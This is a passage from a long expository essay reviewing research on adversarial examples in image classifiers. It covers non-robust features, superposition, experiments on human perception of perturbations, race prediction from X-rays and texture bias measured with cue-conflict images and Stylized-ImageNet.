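The new networks learned almost nothing useful from Nakkiran's examples. Ilyas and colleagues replied that this supports the link they had drawn between transfer and useful features, since alterations that do not fool other networks are also useless for training them. But the rows for the ordinary attack qualify the original result. With a cap on each pixel, the new network gave the shifted label more often than the correct one, so it relied more on the visible animal than on the alteration. Ilyas and colleagues had found the opposite, with 43.7% correct labels and 16.2% shifted ones. Which kind of feature a network relies on more seems to depend on details of the attack and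 the network.

### Why a network can learn from the alterations

A short calculation makes the relabelling result less mysterious. Suppose there are two classes, with labels +1 and −1, and a linear classifier with weights w. The most effective alteration of length ε towards a new label y′ is δ = εy′w/‖w‖, which is a scaled copy of the weights. If the new labels are random, the photographs themselves have no relation to them, so multiplying each altered image by its new label and averaging gives

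$$\mathbb{E}\left[y'(x+\delta)\right]=\epsilon\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

In the average, the photographs cancel out and the first classifier's weights remain. A new classifier that uses this average as its weights reproduces the first one, however small ε is. The alterations pass on whatever the first classifier had learned, including its robust features, which is why those features leak into the new training data when the targets are random.

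With deterministic targets, the visible features push the new classifier towards the wrong label on real images. The earlier worked example had a strong but noisy feature, with mean y and standard deviation 1, and a faint but reliable one, with mean 0.1y and standard deviation 0.02. If we give every image the opposite label and shift both features by 0.2 towards it, then relative to the new labels the first feature averages −1 + 0.2 = −0.8 and the second −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1. The best linear classifier gives them weights of −0.8 and 250. On a real image with y = +1, its average score is −0.8 + 25 = 24.2, with a standard deviation of about 5, so it is almost always right. It has learned the first feature backwards, but the second is reliable enough to outweigh it.

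Real networks are not linear, so the calculation is only a guide, but it suggests two conditions for the experiment to work. The first network must have learned something that predicts the labels of real photographs, and the second must weigh features in roughly the same way as the first. A second network trained by a different method might weigh them differently.

### Features that other training methods hardly use

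Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested non-robust features outside supervised training, the usual kind that learns from labels. They made robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 with the filtering method of Ilyas and colleagues, using supervised networks as the filters. They then trained networks on each version by supervised training and by three methods that ignore the labels:

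- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar internal values to two differently cropped or recoloured copies of an image, and different values to other images.
- Masked image modelling hides patches of an image and trains the network to fill them in.
- A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images.

Li and colleagues tested what the label-free networks had learned by fitting a linear classifier to the networks' internal values and running it on real photographs. They calculated relative usefulness, which is a method's accuracy with the filtered images divided by its accuracy with ordinary ones, and reported the lowest value among the four methods. This was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. In the supervised tests of Ilyas and colleagues, the two had looked almost equally useful, at 0.854 and 0.823.

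Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. They compare these features to backdoors, which are meaningless patterns that someone plants in training images so that a network associates them with a label. The comparison is only partly apt, because non-robust features help to classify unaltered test photographs, where a planted pattern does not occur.

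The low scores would also be unsurprising if the features were real. Each image in the non-robust set looks like a random photograph, and only a faint alteration links it to its label. A network trained to fill in missing patches reduces its error mainly by predicting the large visible shapes, and representing the alteration barely helps. The editing-software grid on truck photographs, imagined earlier, would probably also score badly on this test, even though it would be in the photographs. The score of 0.307 is still better than chance, since for a method that reaches 80% on ordinary photographs it means about 25%, where guessing gives 10%.

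An experiment in the appendix is stronger evidence for their view. Li and colleagues made non-robust images for each label-free method from random noise, so that no visible photograph could affect the training. A contrastive network trained on the contrastive images reached 60.0%. A supervised network trained on the same images reached only 18.7%, although it had the labels and could use any pattern that predicted them. It presumably fitted the training images with other patterns that real photographs lack. The difference was smaller for the diffusion images, where a network trained with diffusion reached 31.1% and no other method exceeded 18.1%. There was almost no difference for masked image modelling, at 22.2% against 21.7%.

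Li and colleagues also found that adversarial examples transfer well between different supervised designs but poorly between training methods. Some of that gap comes from how the attack works. Examples computed from the full contrastive loss lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, while those from a simplified version lowered it to 33.2% and those from the supervised loss to 0.8%.

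A feature can therefore be real even if it fails to transfer between training methods. Photographs can contain patterns that only some learners pick up, just as a dog whistle makes a sound that people can't hear. Li and colleagues do show that a dataset has no single set of non-robust features that every network trained on it will find.

### Superposition

Another explanation is that networks are vulnerable to adversarial attacks because of how they store features. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet computes 1,000 class scores from 512 values. At most 512 directions in that space can be at right angles to one another, so some of the directions the network uses must overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlap does little harm when few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many features slightly so that the effects of the overlaps add up.

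Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied this in small networks. In one version, the input is seven numbers, each giving the evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network must compress the seven numbers into two and compute seven class scores from those two.

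Suppose the network spaces its seven class directions evenly around a circle, about 51 degrees apart. Each class's score is its own evidence plus the evidence for each other class multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two classes' directions. If an input has evidence of 0.7 for class 2 and 0.1 for each of the others, class 2 scores 0.60 and its neighbour, class 3, scores 0.37.

An attacker who wants class 3 to win should change the evidence for each class i in proportion to vᵢ · (v₃ − v₂), where vᵢ is the direction of class i. For an alteration of length 0.15, the result is:

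| Class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Change | −0.08 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.08 | +0.06 | 0 | −0.06 |
| Evidence after | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Class 3 now scores 0.50 and class 2 scores 0.48, so the network outputs "3", although class 2 still has by far the most evidence. The largest changes are to classes 1 and 4, which matter only because their directions overlap with those of 2 and 3. The alteration would look arbitrary to anyone who didn't know the directions. With seven dimensions, the directions could all be at right angles. The attacker could then succeed only by giving class 3 more evidence than class 2, which would also change the correct answer.

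The trained networks behaved much as this geometry predicts. Stevinson and colleagues measured how closely the alterations found by a standard attack matched those given by the formula, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The match was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with ninety classes in thirty. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attacks failed. The geometry can also explain transfer. Separately trained networks arranged their directions differently when the evidence for different classes was unrelated in the training data, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When neighbouring classes tended to occur together, the networks arranged their directions almost identically and 98% transferred.

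The fit is much looser for real image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They checked whether overlaps between class directions predict how an attack affects the classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two units but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Yet *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that the networks' resistance to attack stayed low and roughly flat as the layer widened. Overlap between class directions therefore can't be the main weakness of the wider networks, though overlap in earlier layers might be. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but accept that it may not be necessary.

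Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial vulnerability. They worked with small networks that compress 100 features into 20 values. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability mostly rose with it, while adversarial training reduced both. They could not control superposition in a full-sized network, so they looked for signs of it in ResNet-18s using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's values as a combination of a few features from a long list. The autoencoders reconstructed the values of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. A strong attack also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351.

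*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that other differences between robust and ordinary networks might explain the better reconstruction. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition, and that on simple tasks a network with spare capacity may add features instead.

The relabelling experiment is hard to explain on this account. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the alterations contain interfering combinations of useful features, but they did not test this. In the seven-class example, an alteration towards class 3 mainly raises the evidence for classes 4 and 5. A new network trained on such alterations would learn to treat evidence for classes 4 and 5 as a sign of class 3. That would help it recognise real examples of class 3 only if its own feature directions overlapped in the same way as the original network's.

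Superposition and non-robust features may also belong to one explanation. In the small networks that Elimadi trained, superposition fell because adversarial training removed the non-robust features. Lower superposition could then be a by-product of robustness rather than its cause. Stevinson and colleagues add that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which directions it overlaps with. If so, the data determine whether a feature is useful, while the network helps determine whether it is robust.

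### How often attacks exploit bugs

Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples are quirks of a single network, but did not measure how often an ordinary attack finds them. Crawford and colleagues did so in 2026 by attacking a ResNet-50 and showing each image, before and after the attack, to four copies of the network trained from different random starting weights. An attack scores about 0 on their scale if the copies' answers barely change, which means it exploited a bug in the first network. It scores 1 if the answers change as much as they would between real photographs of the two classes, which means it altered a feature that the copies share.

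| Largest change to a pixel value | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks scoring below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The two types also respond differently to harmless changes. When Crawford and colleagues slightly cropped, rotated and recoloured ordinary adversarial examples, 95% kept the false label. Only 4% of the examples made by Nakkiran's method kept the false label, and 86% went back to the original one.

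Bugs and shared features also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change a little, cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average change per pixel needed to alter the shared features stayed at 0.013. Adversarial training raised this average to 0.051.

However, all the copies had the same design, data and training method. A flaw that this combination always produces would count as a feature, so the measure cannot distinguish regularities in photographs from faults that similar networks share.

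### Evidence from unaltered images

If non-robust features are real regularities, they should affect how networks classify ordinary images. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on five collections of small medical images. Networks trained on the relabelled images got 59.2% right on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on pneumonia X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. The target labels were chosen at random, so some of this accuracy may come from the leakage that Goh found.

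Mouton and colleagues also compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks. On unaltered tissue slides, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 76.1%, as we would expect if non-robust features help. Under blur, noise, contrast changes and similar corruptions, the adversarially trained network did better, with 45.8% accuracy against 24.9% for the ordinary one. So the non-robust features seem to predict the label only while image quality stays the same. They are regularities of the dataset, but they may come from slide preparation and scanning rather than from the tissue.

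Non-robust features can also mislead a network. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. There were 5,002 photographs (10.0%) that only the ordinary network classified correctly, and 2,140 (4.3%) that only the adversarially trained network did. Zhang and colleagues call the second group "jammed" because they think fine patterns in these photographs override the visible object. When they removed fine detail from the jammed photographs, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of them correctly.

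Any two imperfect classifiers would produce part of this result, because they will disagree on some photographs, and a network that is wrong on every photograph in a group can only improve when the photographs change. Zhang and colleagues' further tests are better evidence of where the jamming comes from. When they combined the fine detail of jammed photographs with the coarse content of others, the wrong label carried over in only 0.17% of cases. Cropping 2% off the edges moved 738 photographs out of the jammed group and 873 others into it.

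The jammed photographs also differed between network designs. Of the photographs jammed for at least one of two designs, typically fewer than 15% were jammed for both. Groups of this size would overlap by about 2% by chance, so the designs have something in common, but the overlap would be far larger if the patterns belonged to the photographs alone. Whether a fine pattern misleads a network apparently depends on both the network and the rest of the photograph.

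### How much each account explains

No experiment divides adversarial vulnerability among all these explanations, but the results allow rough estimates for CIFAR-10. Bugs in a single network account for about two-thirds of successful attacks when the perturbation limit is 1/255, and almost none at the usual limit of 8/255. Leakage of robust features accounts for at least a third of what networks learn from random targets, and apparently none of what they learn from deterministic ones. If we square the correlations that Stevinson and colleagues report, overlap between class directions explains about 79% of the variation in how attacks affect the other classes when the last layer has two units, and about 3% when it has ten. Superposition in earlier layers may explain more, but Gorton and Lewis acknowledge they cannot say how much without a way to control superposition in real networks.

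Most attacks at the usual limit therefore exploit patterns that separately trained networks share, and the deterministic relabelling shows that at least some of these patterns predict the labels of unmodified photographs. That is enough for Regularity, as long as "regularity" means a pattern in a particular dataset that networks learn under a particular kind of training. This qualification does little to weaken an argument about ontology, since an ontology is supposed to belong to a particular model. However, it makes the non-robust features of supervised classifiers weak evidence about the categories of a contrastive or diffusion model.

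## Whether people can perceive what the networks use

Non-robust features are real regularities in at least some datasets. The next premise, opacity, is that people cannot perceive or describe them. Ilyas and colleagues inferred this from the features' fragility, without testing people. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) suggests that we might miss such features because our eyesight is too weak or because our minds cannot grasp fine patterns spread across a whole image. Other researchers have tested people, and their results depend heavily on what "imperceptible" means.

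### Four meanings of "imperceptible"

1. Below the threshold of vision. The eye, or even the screen, does not register the alteration. In the best-known adversarial example, a panda that a network labels "gibbon", each pixel value changes by less than 1/255 of its range. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that a standard image file cannot store so small a change.
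2. Visible but unnoticed. The eye registers the alteration, but the person overlooks it unless someone draws attention to it.
3. Noticed but not used for naming. Someone sees a pattern on a photograph of a cat and still calls it a cat.
4. Not expressible in concepts. Someone can see the pattern, perhaps after magnifying it, but can describe it only by listing pixels.

Only the last of these is a feature with no short description. An alteration too faint to see might be easy to describe once magnified, and if people notice a pattern but ignore it when naming the object, they differ from the networks only in how much weight they give it.

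The usual limit on adversarial changes, 8/255 per pixel, is far larger than the change made to the panda image. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) used an image altered by 8/255 to show survey participants what a heavily altered picture looks like.

### A brief look

Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people each picture for 63 to 71 milliseconds, short enough that they made mistakes even on unaltered photographs. In each session, participants chose between two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. The researchers computed each alteration on ten networks at once, since an alteration that fools many networks is more likely to fool a system they cannot inspect. They also put a model of the eye's blurring in front of the networks. The alterations were as large as 32/255, so people could see them, but with unlimited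 time they generally still gave the original label.

An alteration might cause errors just by making the picture messier, so as a control the researchers turned each alteration upside down before adding it. This keeps its overall statistics but breaks its match with the picture. The upside-down alterations changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the real ones succeeded 57% to 89% of the time. Accuracy was lower with the real alterations than with the upside-down ones for 22 of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 16 of the 24 who judged spiders and snakes, and 23 of the 32 who judged the vegetables. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants, and estimates the rise in errors at 4 to 9 percentage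 points.

The control is imperfect because an alteration might cover parts of the picture that people need, while its upside-down version covers other parts. When Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit from the cat and dog test, people still made more errors with the real alterations (13.5%) than with the control (8.9%). They accept that covered details may explain some of the original effect.

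Elsayed and colleagues avoided this problem in another test by offering only wrong answers. A person might see an aeroplane altered so that networks would classify it as a dog, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". People chose the targeted class more often than chance in all three groups, so the alterations biased them towards that class as well as adding noise.

### Small alterations without a time limit

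Veerabadran and colleagues then tested much smaller alterations of 2/255 to 16/255. They showed people two altered versions of the same picture side by side, for as long as they liked, and asked which looked more like a given class. Each of three experiments had nearly 400 participants. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for how far the share of choices matching the networks' predictions exceeded 50%.

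| The two versions | Example question | Excess over 50% | Possible confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat altered to be more or less cat-like to the networks | Which is more like a cat? | 3–5 points | One version may only look sharper |
| Another object altered towards "cat", and the same object with that alteration mirrored | Which is more like a cat? | 5–7 points | One version looks more distorted |
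| Another object altered towards "cat" or towards "truck" | Which is more like a cat? Which is more like a truck? | 5–7 points | The questions make little sense |

The last experiment is the most convincing because its result depended on people giving different answers to different questions about the same pair of pictures. A difference in sharpness or distortion would not make their answers change with the question.

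The effect is real but small. With alterations of size 2/255, people in this experiment gave the predicted answer 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network the attackers had not used to make the alterations. If every person had the same 52% chance on every picture, a majority vote would need roughly 700 people to match the network.

So alterations of 2/255 are not entirely below the threshold of human vision. But this doesn't show that people respond to the non-robust features in them. Goh's work on leakage showed that an attack also shifts robust features slightly, and people might be responding only to those. A further experiment by Veerabadran and colleagues fits this explanation. It compared alterations from a convolutional network with alterations from a self-attention network, which relates distant parts of an image directly. People judged the self-attention network's pictures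 to be more like the target class, by 10 to 13 points. That network's alterations also followed the edges of objects more closely, and people can see and describe edges.

The experiments are therefore evidence that people and networks give different weight to whatever part of the alteration people respond to. They do not show what the rest of the alteration contains.

### Guessing the machine's label

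If a pattern made sense to people, they should be able to guess what a network would call it. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested this with 1,800 people in eight experiments. Many of the pictures were fooling images, which look like abstract patterns or television static but which a network confidently labels as a familiar object. Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the share of people who agreed with the network more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and calculated the average agreement.

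| Task | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract pattern: network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract pattern: network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract pattern: 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Static: choose among eight images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digit: nine labels | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
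| Photograph with a noisy patch: two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Altered 3D object: two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures give very different impressions. In the task with 48 labels, a person who matched the network on two of 48 images counted as above chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that about 45% of people would have met this criterion without seeing the images. Across the two versions of this task, none of the 335 people matched the network on even half of the images.

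Agreement also depended on which wrong answers people were offered. One picture contained a fluorescent orange curve that the network labelled "volcano". When Dujmović and colleagues offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the alternatives, the orange curve no longer helped people choose. Across ten such pictures, agreement was 28.5%, compared with 49.8% with random alternatives and 25% by chance. They also made new static images, on which people agreed with the networks at chance level.

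Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda, but they argue that this failure may reflect the limits of people's eyesight and not their concepts. A network receives the exact pixel values, while people have to look at a screen. Dujmović and colleagues reply that acuity cannot be the main explanation, because one algorithm produced both images people could decipher and images they could not. Other attacks change an object's colour or pose, which anyone can see. In their view, networks often use features "that humans can see but ignore".

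The task may also account for some of the disagreement. Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. People can make this distinction, but a classifier has to pick the best label it has.

For pictures such as the orange curve, the evidence favours the view that people and networks give the same feature different weight. People see the curve but don't think it is enough to identify a volcano. The static images are better candidates for patterns with no short description, although people may find them hard partly because they are unfamiliar, since participants in Zhou and Firestone's study improved with practice on its static images. The experiments do not show that the patterns in fooling images help a network classify real photographs, so even if people can't read those patterns, that would not establish Opacity for the features that satisfy Regularity.

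### Small parts of familiar patterns

A feature that looks meaningless by itself could still be part of something people recognise. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, call this entanglement. A robust feature might respond to the shape of a whole dog, and a non-robust one to the texture of the dog's nose. The texture predicts "dog" because it occurs on dogs, but it is small and faint enough for an attacker to change. The attacker only wants to change the network's response, so the altered texture need not look like a nose. Alternatively, non-robust features might respond to artefacts of the dataset that have nothing to do with the visible animal.

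Springer and colleagues tested the hypothesis with the methods of Ilyas and colleagues:

1. They trained a network on a relabelled set with deterministic targets, which teaches it the visible features backwards.
2. They rebuilt the test photographs by filtering them through an adversarially trained network, to leave only robust features useful.
3. They tested the network from the first step on the rebuilt photographs.

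The network's accuracy on the rebuilt photographs was 11.1% to 14.3% for CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, depending on how robust the rebuilding network was. For a nine-class version of ImageNet, it was 21.8% to 24.4%, about twice the chance level of 11.1%. If the network's non-robust features were unrelated to the robust ones, the rebuilt photographs would have contained nothing to help it, and the features it had learned backwards should have pushed its accuracy below chance.

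This is moderate evidence for entanglement on ImageNet and weak evidence on CIFAR-10. The test also relies on rebuilding to remove the unrelated non-robust features, and Crawford and colleagues' later results suggest that some survive. Springer and colleagues claim only that many non-robust features are entangled, not that all are. People could describe an entangled feature, for example as "the texture of a dog's nose", even though nobody could identify it by looking at the alteration.

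### Alterations made with adversarially trained networks

Faint details can mislead an ordinary network, but an attack on an adversarially trained one has to change larger patterns. To test whether people would recognise those patterns, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people altered photographs for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine animal categories. The largest alterations in the main comparison moved a photograph a Euclidean distance of 30, while two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Spread evenly over the image, an alteration of that size changes each pixel value by about 20 on the 0-to-255 scale.

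Alterations from an ordinary network hardly affected people's answers. With alterations of length 30 from an adversarially trained network, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a photograph of the target animal, with the same limit on length, had no such effect. The disruption was about the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so the brief look was not responsible. It typically took an alteration about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as much as the networks'.

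People can evidently see the features these attacks change and use them to name what an image shows. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) similarly finds that attack images which fool leading networks often fool people too. In such cases the "correct" label no longer describes what people see, so the network's answer should not count as evidence of non-human features.

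However, a network can share these features with people and still classify many images differently. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures. Each picture was one that two adversarially trained networks confidently put in different classes. Sixty people chose between the two labels. Each of the four networks agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while a person's choice matched the majority answer of the other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

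The first of these figures is less striking than it looks, because the average over the four networks has to be 50%. The two networks always give opposite answers, so exactly one of them agrees with any given person. The experiment does show that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others. A fairer comparison uses 17 adversarially trained networks that Reznik and colleagues had not used to make the pictures. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these networks were no closer to human judgments.

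Adversarial training therefore makes the changes to a photograph that alter a network's classification much easier for people to interpret, but it does not make the network's categories human. The disagreements in Reznik and colleagues' experiment could reflect any of the three grades of difference, because the experiment does not show which features caused them.

### Race in medical X-rays

The strongest case for Opacity may come from unaltered medical images. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social category, not a biological one. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random member of a group than to a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1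 is perfect. On data from other sources, the networks' AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

Gichoya and colleagues first looked for familiar explanations. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, diagnoses gave at most 0.61, and a model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. Removing bone density information from the X-rays left the AUC for Black patients at about 0.95, so the brightest parts of the image were not responsible either.

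They then tried to find where in the image the information lies:

- Filtering. A low-pass filter keeps an image's coarse structure and removes fine detail, while a high-pass filter does the opposite. Networks trained on low-pass images kept performing well until the images were severely degraded. Networks trained on high-pass images performed well even when no anatomy was discernible.
- Resolution. AUC stayed above 0.95 for images of 160 by 160 pixels or more, and was still better than chance at 4 by 4.
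- Noise and blur. AUC fell to between 0.74 and 0.80 for noisy images, and to between 0.64 and 0.72 for blurred ones.
- Cropping. In most cases, one ninth of the image was enough for almost the same performance as the whole.

The information is therefore spread over much of the image and over both coarse and fine patterns. Limited eyesight is unlikely to explain why people miss it, since the coarse patterns are large enough to see. The spread also makes the cue unlike typical non-robust features, such as those that help networks classify other biomedical images, although a cue that remains usable after filtering may still be disrupted by an adversarial attack.

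The evidence about human experts is weaker. Gichoya and colleagues describe a widespread but tacit belief among radiologists that identifying race from such images is almost impossible. This belief doesn't show how well radiologists would do if tested, especially after practice with feedback. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* also remarks that nobody had known racial identity was recognisable from these scans. But people may overlook a cue because they have never had a reason to look for it.

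Gichoya and colleagues could not identify any image feature that explained the networks' performance, though they allow that a combination of features might be partly responsible. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a later study of heart ultrasound, points to such a combination. It finds that networks predict age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos, but predict race less accurately and generalise poorly to other institutions. Its experiments suggest that the networks predict race indirectly, through known characteristics that are more common in some groups than in others. People can describe these characteristics, but the study does not identify what networks use in X-rays, where they predicted race much more accurately and continued to do so at new hospitals.

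If radiologists are right about what they can see, they cannot perceive the X-ray cue. That does not show that the cue lacks a short description, and failing to find one among the obvious candidates is only limited evidence that it does. A cue made of many slight differences in anatomy could be tedious to list even if each difference were easy to describe.

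## Texture bias and how it is measured

Unlike most non-robust features, texture is plainly visible, so the question is how much weight networks and people give it. Geirhos and colleagues measured this in 2018 with what became the standard test. Later researchers have objected to its images, its scoring and the conclusion that networks depend on texture.

### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos and colleagues define an object's shape as the set of contours that describe its three-dimensional form, including those inside the silhouette. They define a texture as an image whose statistics stay the same from place to place. A texture can be made of almost anything, including small objects with shapes of their own, so a picture packed with bottles counts as a bottle texture.

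In their first, simpler tests, people and four CNNs recognised almost all of 160 objects photographed on white backgrounds, and did equally well on greyscale copies and on 48 images of textures. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and line drawings. This could be because the networks needed texture, or because CNNs tend to do badly on any image that looks unlike their training photographs.

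To avoid this problem, Geirhos and colleagues made cue-conflict images, which look more natural and contain both a shape and a texture, usually from different categories. They used style transfer, a method that adjusts the pixels of an image until a CNN responds to it in two prescribed ways. The CNN's deeper layers should respond as they do to the object photograph, position by position, which preserves the object's layout. The texture photograph contributes only a table of correlations between types of unit:

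$$G_{ij}=\sum_{p}F_i(p)\,F_j(p)$$

Here F_i(p) is the value of unit type i at position p in the image. The sum runs over all positions, so the table records which patterns occur together but not where.

The images covered 16 categories, including cat, elephant, clock and bottle. Each pairing of a shape category with a texture category had five images, for a total of 1,280. In 80 of these, shape and texture came from the same category, so the score uses only the other 1,200.

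Each image appeared for 300 milliseconds (the paper's appendix gives 200), followed by a noise mask. Observers then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The researchers told them there was no right or wrong answer. Ten people took part in this experiment, and 97 took part across the study's nine experiments. For the networks, the researchers mapped ImageNet's 1,000 labels to the same 16 categories.

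The score, shape bias, is

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

where the two counts are the answers that name the shape category and the texture category. Answers that name any other category are left out.

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

When Geirhos and colleagues told another ten people to ignore the shapes and name the textures, the participants still showed a substantial shape bias, so the human result does not depend on neutral instructions. But when the researchers filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white, the networks preferred texture less strongly. This was an early sign that the networks' result depends partly on how the images are made.

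### Networks limited to small patches

A texture has the same statistics everywhere, so a network that classifies images by texture only needs small regions. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built networks that can only use such regions. They made BagNet from a ResNet-50 by replacing many of the filters that combine neighbouring positions with filters that process one position at a time. Each feature is therefore computed from a patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels across, depending on the version. The photographs are 224 pixels across, so a 9-pixel patch covers about 0.16% of the image.

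A BagNet scores every patch for every class and averages the results:

$$\text{score}_c(x)=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}w_c\cdot f(x_p)$$

Here x_p is one of the P patches, f gives its features and w_c holds the weights for class c. The arrangement of the patches does not affect the output. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five unconnected wheels would give such a network more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle.

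BagNets nevertheless do well on ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues report a top-5 accuracy of 70.0% for the 9-pixel version, which is the share of images whose correct label was among the network's five highest-scoring labels out of 1,000. Brendel and Bethge's 17-pixel version matched AlexNet at 80.5%, and their 33-pixel version reached 87.6%. A standard ResNet-50 gets 92.9%.

Local information is therefore enough to classify most ImageNet photographs. Ordinary CNNs may also use other information, so Brendel and Bethge looked for similarities between them and models limited to local information. They scrambled photographs in a way that kept the correlations G but destroyed the overall layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled images very hard to recognise. This test favours networks like VGG-16, because the scrambling preserves statistics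 computed from a CNN's units.

Brendel and Bethge used a second test that avoids this weakness. They blanked out parts of an image separately and then together. If a network simply adds up local evidence, the drop in the class score from blanking the parts together should equal the sum of the separate drops. For VGG-16, this roughly held for parts more than 30 pixels apart. In deeper and more accurate networks, distant parts interacted more.

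The patches most informative to BagNets often showed small shapes rather than textures. The networks recognised flamingos by their beaks, book jackets by the lettering and bridegrooms by the place where the suit meets the neck. They often recognised the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because people hold the fish up for the photograph. A network can therefore rely on local information without relying on texture.

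### Training on Stylized-ImageNet

If small patches are enough to classify ImageNet images, training puts little pressure on a network to learn anything harder. Geirhos and colleagues tested this explanation by making Stylized-ImageNet, which redraws each ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from 79,434. The objects mostly keep their shapes, but local texture is no longer very useful for predicting the label. The researchers used a different style-transfer method from the one used for the cue-conflict images, so that the results would not depend on a single method.

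The table shows top-5 accuracy for networks trained and tested on the same collection.

| Network | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |

As intended, small patches of an image are no longer enough to classify it in Stylized-ImageNet. Training on this dataset raised the shape bias of ResNet-50 from 22% to 81%. Since the network's design had not changed, its preference for texture must have come largely from the training data. The network trained on Stylized-ImageNet was less accurate on ordinary photographs, ranking the correct label first 60.2% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the standard network.

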